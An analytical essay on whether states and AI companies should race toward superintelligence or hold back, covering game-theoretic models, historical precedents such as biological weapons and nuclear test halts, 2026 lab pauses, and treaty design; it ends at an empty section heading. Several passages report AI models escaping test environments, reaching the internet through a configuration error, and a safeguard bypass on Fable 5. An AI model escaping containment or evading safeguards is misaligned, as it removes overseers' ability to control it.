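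Mateusz thinks an American project to gain world dominance may prompt a Chinese one, rather than the reverse, much as the Manhattan Project led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear weapons. If he is right, not starting such a project would avoid provoking a Chinese one. But stopping an American project already under way might not lead China to stop, because by then China might have its own reasons to continue.

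An American pause in training frontier models would not change China's domestic reasons for adopting AI or its desire for its own chips. But it might still slow Chinese developers by leaving them fewer American advances to learn from. The claim that rivals would not choose to slow down is therefore more plausible than the claim that they could maintain their pace.

### Katzke and Futerman's case against racing

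The case for staying ahead is strongest if the first country to build superintelligence could use it to overpower all others. Katzke and Futerman assume this for the sake of argument, and also that governments understand the stakes and care most about survival. They argue that a race would then defeat its own purpose, because the winner would have to overcome three dangers.

The first danger is war. A system that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Such a large project would be hard to keep secret. The leader would need good security to stop foreign spies from stealing the model and erasing its advantage, but that security would give the rival more reason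 to attack. The rival might hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI system. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew very quickly, because other countries would otherwise keep up. But rapid growth would leave researchers little time to replace control methods that worked only on weaker systems.

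Even an AI system that stays under human control could destroy the democracy it was built to protect. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. If the project were run quickly and in secret, voters and courts would have little chance to prevent one.

A country would have to avoid all three dangers, so even fairly good odds on each leave it a poor chance of success. An 80% chance of avoiding each one would give it about a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

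On the danger of war, Rendall and colleagues add that a race could turn a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into one.

The argument applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves gradually, other states can probably keep up, and their case doesn't cover ordinary competition over chatbots, robots or medical AI. It also doesn't show that a state should hold back alone. In their trust dilemma, a state that restrains itself alone gets the worst result, and they recommend an agreement with verification. Their reasoning about war even suggests a danger in stopping alone, because a state that had stopped and then saw its rival nearing superintelligence would have the same reason to attack.

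In one example, a government would rationally build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, ending in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the US government considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

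The decision depends on how the government weighs loss of control against Chinese domination. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Holding back would then mean a 2% chance of losing control and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Holding back would be the better choice if the government thought domination less than about 44% as bad as loss of control. Some disagreements about racing are therefore about values, and better estimates of the risk would not settle them.

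### When pausing is the better choice

Edward Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to stop. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The choice depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the cost of a catastrophe and how uncertain the result is. There are four possible situations:

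| Situation | What the states do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe harmony** | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe more than losing |
| **Preemption** | Both race | The states are close together and fear losing more than a catastrophe |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Each prefers to pause, but only if the other does |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

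A simplified version of the game shows where the boundaries come from. A state gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and a catastrophe subtracts *C* from both states' payoffs. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Each state has a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If both race, a state has a 42.5% chance of winning safely (half of 85%) and faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, whoever wins. A lone racer wins safely 76.5% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 13.5% (90% of 15%). This gives the following payoffs for one of the states:

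| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| **State races** | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Against a rival that pauses, pausing is better if 0.5 is more than 0.765 − 0.135*C*, which means that *C* must be above about 1.96. Against a rival that races, *C* must be above about 21.7. The results are:

- **Below 1.96**, each state races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both paused.
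- **Between 1.96 and 21.7**, each state wants to do what the other does, as in the trust dilemma, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- **Above 21.7**, each state pauses even if the other races.

Pausing alone is hard to justify because it achieves little. It reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, since the rival will probably win and its AI is just as dangerous. It also reduces the state's own chance of winning safely from 42.5% to 10%. Pausing makes sense only if the government considers a catastrophe more than 21 times as bad as winning safely is good. Some would say that human extinction easily meets this standard, but a government that thinks mainly about the next election may disagree.

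A state has less to fear from losing the race if it would still share in the benefits. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds would fall to about 1.07 and 14.9. Promises to share the gains from superintelligence could make restraint easier, if rivals believed them.

The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. They also argue that a joint pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, with over 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But much of their evidence concerns researchers and the public rather than the governments that would decide whether to pause. They also cite President Biden's order on AI safety, which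 is no longer in force.

### How dangerous the rival's AI would be

In the simplified game, both states are equally careful, but there is little evidence on whether this is true of the United States and China. Passing one of China's security assessments for public AI services, for example, is weak evidence that a developer could control a much more capable system.

Small differences in carefulness have large effects on the case for pausing alone. The table keeps a racing state's own risk at 15% and varies its rival's:

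| Chance of catastrophe if the rival races and wins | Total risk if both race | Total risk if the state pauses alone | *C* above which pausing alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 12.5% | 9% | 9.3 |
| **15%** | 15% | 13.5% | 21.7 |
| **20%** | 17.5% | 18% | Never |

If the rival is much more reckless, holding back makes a catastrophe more likely because it lets the more dangerous side win. In that case even a state that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would race. People who favour racing and those who favour restraint may therefore fear catastrophe equally and disagree only about how careful the rival is.

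Pausing alone looks much better if any state that races can cause a catastrophe. In the game only the winner can, but a developer could lose control of a system without winning the race. Suppose each state that races has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 28% if two states race, and a state that pauses alone reduces it to 15%. That state now prefers pausing against a racing rival if *C* is above about 2.2, instead of 21.7.

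The choice between these versions matters more than most of the numbers. If the danger comes mainly from whoever builds superintelligence first, a state that stops while its rival continues does little to reduce it, but if every advanced project is dangerous in itself, each one that stops makes the world safer.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Companies face a similar choice, often with competitors closer behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the takeoff period. They complete it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

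Only Gan's results for the common rule are findings. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on making models more capable, and sets the strength of competition so that they choose that share.

The labs race because each weighs delay differently from the group. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the hazard, a running total of the risk from month to month, by at least

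*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 7.5% and π of one half, the required reduction is about 8.3%. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because nobody gains a head start and the labs count all the danger they create. The labs would therefore jointly choose a much slower pace than any of them would choose alone.

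The next table shows what happens if one lab cuts its capability research while the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's compute for capability research | Rivals' compute for capability research | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if a common rule sets the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
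| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a lab that almost stops achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would. The total risk falls from 75% to 57%, mostly because the lab's own work becomes safer. Its rivals also slow down, but this accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points, since the total risk would have been about 61% if they had stayed at 50%.

When one of *N* labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if winning the market is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab is worth without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is the value Gan uses in his main example, so a small slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on its rivals there. Different assumptions about the market could turn their response in either direction.

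The size of the results depends on the assumptions, though a common rule remains slower and safer than racing in the other cases Gan reports:

- **A lower danger.** If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%.
- **A slower takeoff.** If racing labs need 36 months instead of 18, they need 84 months under a common rule, and the risk falls from 75% to 4%.
- **A different number of labs.** Two racing labs take about 28 months and have a 53% risk. Four or five take under 15 months and have an 81% risk.

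The model doesn't work when racing carries less than about a 12% risk. Below that level, the labs would go faster even without a prize for being ahead, so no strength of competition leads them to choose the 50% share that Gan assumes. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though the questions weren't specifically about a fast takeoff. The labs in the model also choose a fixed share of research at the start, so they can't wait to see whether a competitor keeps its promise.

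Gan finds one way other than a common rule to slow the labs to the same pace. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would lose their reason to hurry. But foreign developers could read the discoveries too, which would help them catch up.

### What one country's restraint achieves

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign follower to the same model, six months behind the leader and building up safety knowledge half as fast. The slower rate is another assumption about how careful rivals are. When both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model is 80%.

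The common rule that works well for three domestic labs is too slow when there is a foreign competitor. If the leading country held its labs to 0.06% of compute for capability research, the foreign follower would overtake them after about 14 months. The leader has to use at least 0.85% to stay ahead until the end of the takeoff period, which is still far below the 50% it uses when racing.

Other forms of restraint have very different effects:

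| What the leading country does while the follower races | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Races at full speed** | 80% |
| **Pauses for 12 months at the start and moves the compute into safety research** | 29% |
| **Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout** | 41% |
| **Spends 2.5% on capability research and 5% on safety throughout** | 57% |
| **Makes its researchers use older AI models** | 87% |
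| **Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling** | 97% |

In one model, a year-long pause by both countries reduces the risk to 27%, and a pause by the leader alone does almost as well. The leader uses the year to learn how to make later systems safer and still finishes first. This is the strongest modelling result in favour of holding back alone, and it contradicts the claim that a pause is useless unless rivals join it.

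The last two policies in the table reduce the danger from the leader's own AI, from 75% to 65% with the ceiling on monthly risk and to 68% with the rule about older models. But both slow the leader down late in the takeoff, when systems are most capable. The follower then draws level, and there are two very dangerous projects instead of one. A government that plans to hold back alone should therefore do so early, even though the danger will seem less urgent then.

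The low risk from an early pause in Gan's main calculation depends heavily on the assumption that all danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, for example because that country uses its AI to protect the world. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, most of the pause's benefit can disappear. For a 24-month pause by both countries, the risk is 7% with this assumption and 79% without it. Anyone who doubts that being first brings decisive power will find the assumption hard to accept.

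### Turning a pause into an offer

A leader that can pause for a limited time without losing its position could use the pause to invite its rival to join. A leader six months ahead that paused for three months would lose at most half its lead if the rival refused. The offer could work in the trust dilemma but would fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

Once both sides have paused, each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. Gan calculates how long an agreement could last despite this risk. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because 32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2 is roughly 2.5, the payoff from complying.

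The time available to catch a cheat shrinks during the pause, because each country keeps adding compute. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier, but it would need only 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to work harder to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start and by 1.80 after two years. Before monitoring is subtracted, cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so after two years both countries would rather race. In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

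Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until at least month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, while doubling it would make any agreement impossible. Rivals have less time to react when they are more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the two countries would never reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

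## Cases in which one side held back

The usual objection to unilateral restraint is that rivals will carry on and take over the work. This can be checked against cases in which governments gave up weapons, tests or research before others agreed to do the same, and in which AI companies paused parts of their own work in 2026. The rivals' response matters most, but the reason for stopping is also important, because a government that gives up something of little use loses little even if nobody follows.

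### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. A six-month review had concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that Soviet leaders, by contrast, decided at some point between 1969 and 1971 to build a very large new biological weapons programme based on genetic engineering. In April 1972 they signed the convention that banned such weapons, and they violated it for about 20 years.

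Zilinskas gives reasons other than a rival's restraint for the Soviet decision to expand its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had been working on these weapons since the 1920s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the country's leaders, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten medicines but would give full support for one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought it was pointless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons.

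Nixon's decision may have helped Smirnov's opponents, because it suggested that biological weapons weren't worth having. To win the argument, Smirnov needed people to believe that the Americans were still working on them. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told other generals that the work had moved to private companies and universities. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories much the same. When Soviet officials visited former American weapons facilities in August 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence reportedly added to the suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme.

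If this account is right, the Soviet programme grew partly because its supporters could claim that the United States was still competing. Better proof of the American halt might have weakened that claim. But Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence already knew the Americans had stopped and did not necessarily tell the decision-makers, so inspections might not have been enough.

The Soviet documents are still secret, and Zilinskas relies largely on scientists who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Nobody can say what the Soviet government would have done if Nixon had kept the American programme. But it seems unlikely to have done less, since an open American programme would have made Smirnov's case easier to argue.

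### Nuclear tests

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. In early November all three stopped while they negotiated a test ban, though no treaty required them to. France had not joined the pause and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

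The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It had probably prepared them while the talks were still under way, because a series of that size takes months to organise. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months. The crisis over Berlin, where the Wall had gone up in August, may explain the timing better than any plan to exploit the pause from the start.

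Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests again in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 18 months. When he announced another halt in October 1991, others followed. France stopped in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt that October, which President Clinton later extended. Britain had to stop too, because it used the American test site in Nevada. France carried out a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996, and China kept testing until July 1996, shortly before the countries signed a test-ban treaty.

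Gorbachev's second halt to nuclear testing succeeded where the first had failed because the Cold War was ending and the United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it had less to learn from new ones. China had carried out fewer than 50 and was the last to stop, which fits the view that a country that is behind has more reason to continue. The American halt did not move any testing to China, because each country tests its own weapons for its own reasons.

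### Limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. He objected to paying for research that required destroying more embryos. Scientists could still use private or state money, and other countries were free to set their own rules.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited the main stem-cell discoveries made before the policy. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes discovered at about the same time. For example, if American papers building on RNA interference had doubled from 50 to 100 a year while those building on stem-cell discoveries had risen only from 50 to 62, the shortfall in stem-cell research would be 38%.

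The actual shortfall was 35% to 40%. Most of it occurred between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities caught up almost completely, which Furman and colleagues attribute to new funding. Work with foreign partners was also less affected than purely American work, probably because some of those partners worked under looser rules.

Some of the activity therefore moved to other funders at home and to collaborations abroad. But the study does not give a leakage rate. It compares American research with research elsewhere, so part of the American shortfall could reflect faster growth in other countries. It also uses RNA interference as a comparison field. If that field grew unusually fast in the United States, stem-cell research would appear to have lost more than it did.

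The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* goes further and argues that the policy increased funding worldwide by prompting American states, companies and charities to step in. The recovery at elite universities is evidence that other funders stepped in, but it does not show that total funding was higher than it would have been without the policy.

A similar limit on federal money would do even less to slow frontier AI, because companies already pay for most of it. A ban on the work itself would be harder to get around at home and would give developers a stronger reason to move abroad.

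### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

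The order restrained an American company, but it was also an external curb, because the government cited national security and aimed the ban at foreigners. It stopped people from using two Anthropic models and kept the company's foreign employees from working on them, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that used this method to find a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, anyone who wanted this ability could have switched to another company's model.

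In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir uses the June order to argue that the world has lost the ability to stop AI. He also says that Chinese chipmaking capability "migrated rather than disappeared" under American export controls. The order shows that a government gains little by restricting one company's product when competitors sell similar ones. It doesn't show migration, because the other models had the ability before Anthropic switched off its own. A rule covering all American developers would have closed off more alternatives.

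### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Anthropic also paused some training that summer.

In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws.

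OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

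OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. By 26 November it had released the newer models Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. OpenAI's customers therefore waited only weeks for a new model.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay. It had planned to start pre-training its next flagship model in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller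 research projects continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

### What rivals did during the pauses

In August, competitors seemed to be slowing down too. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. But he pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement. They may have had other reasons for caution, such as a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release.

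Google released Gemini Neon and OpenAI released new models in November, while Anthropic was delaying its training run. These releases don't show that anyone took advantage of the delay, because the companies must have trained the models before Anthropic announced it. Better evidence would be a competitor starting its next training run earlier or making it larger, but outsiders usually can't see this.

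The Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded in July, before OpenAI's August pause, so the pause cannot explain its success. There is no sign that Chinese developers caught up during the pauses, but the July and late November estimates of their lag come from different measurements, and models that Chinese companies trained during the pauses may not appear until 2027.

These episodes provide little evidence of what would happen if a state held back. An 11-day pause by one company can delay the frontier by at most 11 days, far too little to detect when estimates of the gap between countries differ by months. American competitors could also keep working during the pause, which a government restriction would have prevented.

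OpenAI also paused partly to fix problems it already had. A company that can't keep its own models off the internet has good reason to stop out of self-interest alone. A state that paused to prevent a future danger would give up more for a less certain benefit.

Slowing down may even benefit a company financially. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that investors can more easily see a path to profit if labs stop spending billions on an endless race. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay. But a broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index, so the delay may not have contributed to the rise.

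### Calls to slow down together

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. It can still choose to pause, as it did later that year, but competitors can no longer count on it to do so.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this process. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate pause.

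Amodei took up the phrase in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks later.

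The second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, contains more specific proposals for Congress. The government would be able to block dangerous training runs and releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. This rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement and would put a gap between successive generations of AI even if AI did most of the research.

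OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded the same day with a proposal to limit how much smarter than humans AI may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before moving to the next level. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that labs calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

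David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes a slowdown, though his company makes its money selling the chips that AI developers use. Competition law is another obstacle, because a private agreement between competitors to slow down might count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A limit set by law would avoid this problem and also bind companies that had not volunteered.

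Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether two companies might slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible when AI capabilities get ahead of it. Suppose the companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the companies could advance capabilities. If both kept to that speed, their profits would grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Racing would add 5 percentage points of growth, so both would be better off slowing down if racing also brought a constant risk of more than 5% a year that a disaster would end their profits for good.

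The two companies might still race, because each could gain by getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only slowing down is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, as in the trust dilemma. A public statement could then help if it convinced each company that the other would slow down.

Secrecy makes this harder. If a company can keep a new model hidden for months before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

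### When others follow

| Case | Who held back, and why | What rivals did | Whether the work moved | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | United States, which saw little military value in them | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | No evidence that it did | Soviet scientists wanted funding; officials claimed that US work continued |
| **Nuclear tests, 1958–61** | Soviet Union, United States and Britain, during talks | All three stopped; the Soviet Union resumed first | No | Berlin crisis |
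| **Nuclear tests, 1985–87** | Soviet Union, to persuade others to stop | The United States kept testing | No | Cold War distrust |
| **Nuclear tests, 1991–96** | Soviet Union, then France and the United States | China continued until 1996 | No | End of the Cold War; less to learn from new tests |
| **Stem-cell funding, 2001** | US government, on ethical grounds | Other countries and private funders continued | Partly | Growth of research abroad |
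| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026** | US government, citing national security | Other companies kept selling similar models | Unknown; users could switch | Other models may already have had the same ability |
| **AI training pauses, 2026** | OpenAI and Anthropic, for safety and security | Some companies seemed to slow down in August; releases continued in November | No sign so far | Repairs, planned government checks, commercial interests |

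The cases are too few and too different to prove a rule, but rivals were most willing to follow when they had little to gain by continuing and could see that the other side had stopped. Both conditions held for nuclear testing in 1992, and instruments can detect large nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Stopping work on biological weapons is harder to verify because a weapons laboratory can look like a medical one. Some of the American facilities that the Soviet delegation visited in 1972 were being converted into cancer laboratories.

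Frontier AI currently meets neither condition well. Developers expect to gain a great deal from the next models, and outsiders can't easily tell what a large data centre is training, even though the data centre itself is hard to hide. But developers may be more willing to stop if they fear that their own systems will harm them, as OpenAI's pauses suggest.

The clearest loss from holding back came in 1961, when the Soviet Union was ready to resume nuclear testing and the United States was not. A state that pauses AI training could reduce the risk of a similar loss by keeping its data centres and research teams ready to restart. But its rivals might take those preparations as a sign that it planned to break the pause.

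## When an agreement to hold back can last

No court can make a powerful state keep its word, so an agreement between such states lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to leaving, given how the others would respond. A state that pauses development but stays ready to resume may alarm its rivals, but it also gives them a reason to keep the agreement, since breaking it would restart the race.

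### Why broad agreements tend to be shallow

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied this problem for pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, and a country outside still enjoys the cleaner air that members pay for. Barrett finds that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

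Suppose ten countries can each hold back. A country that does so loses 5 units but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten hold back, each gets 20 − 5 = 15. But a country that leaves the agreement still gets 18 from the other nine and loses nothing, so it leaves. Others do the same until three members remain, with 6 − 5 = 1 each. If one of these left, the remaining two would each get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they would give up and the one that left would get nothing. The three therefore keep the agreement, while the other seven get 6 each without holding back.

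A greater danger doesn't necessarily lead more countries to hold back. If each country's restraint were worth 4 to everyone instead of 2, two members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the stable agreement would shrink from three members to two, even though full cooperation would bring each country 35.

AI is more promising than pollution in one respect, because only a handful of states can change its course. With the original numbers, an agreement among three states would include all of them. But one outsider with a dangerous model might undo everything the members had achieved, whereas a polluter outside an agreement only adds its own emissions to the total.

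Deeper emissions cuts make leaving a climate treaty more tempting. Suppose members can punish a country that leaves by ending trade worth 3 to it. If the treaty requires a cut that costs the country 2 and brings it a benefit of 1, leaving saves it 1, which is less than the trade it would lose, so it stays. If the cut costs 8 and brings it a benefit of 2, leaving saves it 6, and the punishment is too weak to keep it in. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* draws on Barrett's work to argue that a treaty with many members and deep cuts needs strong penalties both for staying out and for joining and then cheating.

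### Waiting until enough others have joined

Many environmental treaties take effect only once a minimum number of countries have joined, which removes the fear of acting alone. In a trust dilemma with three states, a government may race because it doubts that both of its rivals will hold back. If a treaty took effect only when all three had joined, the government could sign however little it trusted the others, because if either refused, all three would carry on as before.

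Barrett (2016) argues in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* that states struggle to enforce cooperation but can coordinate fairly easily. A threshold turns the decision to join into a coordination problem, but it does nothing to stop a member from cheating later.

The threat to abandon the treaty also has to be believable. The ten countries above could agree that the treaty lapses unless all of them join, and each would then prefer 15 to nothing. But if nine joined and one refused, the nine could still get 18 − 5 = 13 each by keeping the treaty. The tenth country might therefore refuse and expect the others to keep it anyway.

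A high threshold also gives every holdout a veto. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and 30 years later it still hasn't taken effect. A low threshold can leave out a country that matters, as when the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect in 2005 without the United States. An AI treaty could set its threshold as a share of the world's compute. By Epoch AI's customs estimates, the United States has 72% and China about 10%, so the two together would meet an 80% threshold without Taiwan, which makes nearly all the chips.

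### Clubs that make staying out expensive

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members. The tariff would penalize countries for staying outside the club, unlike a border carbon charge, which depends on the emissions from making each product.

Suppose joining costs a country $5 billion a year, and each percentage point of tariff costs it $2 billion. A 3% tariff would cost $6 billion, so the country would join. If members doubled the carbon price, joining might cost four times as much, because the country would have to cut more emissions and pay more for each cut. The tariff would then have to exceed 10%. Tariffs also raise prices for the members that impose them, which limits how high a tariff they can credibly threaten.

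Clubs can also offer rewards. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) considers payments between countries alongside trade restrictions. Christoph proposes a trading system for training runs in which permit sales could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club of this kind for AI, under a system called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write minimum safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Members would ban products whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

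Under one version of the standards, national regulators would license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and each model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach that 10²⁴ threshold in about a month.

Each member would rather leave the burden of punishing outsiders to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. But if a few key markets left, that could start a cascade of departures.

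Companies would deal with their own country's regulator rather than foreign inspectors. This protects trade secrets, but a government determined to cheat would control the main inspector. The proposal covers only civilian AI, since Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder. A government could therefore avoid the standards by moving a project into its armed forces.

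### When two large states agree and a third stays out

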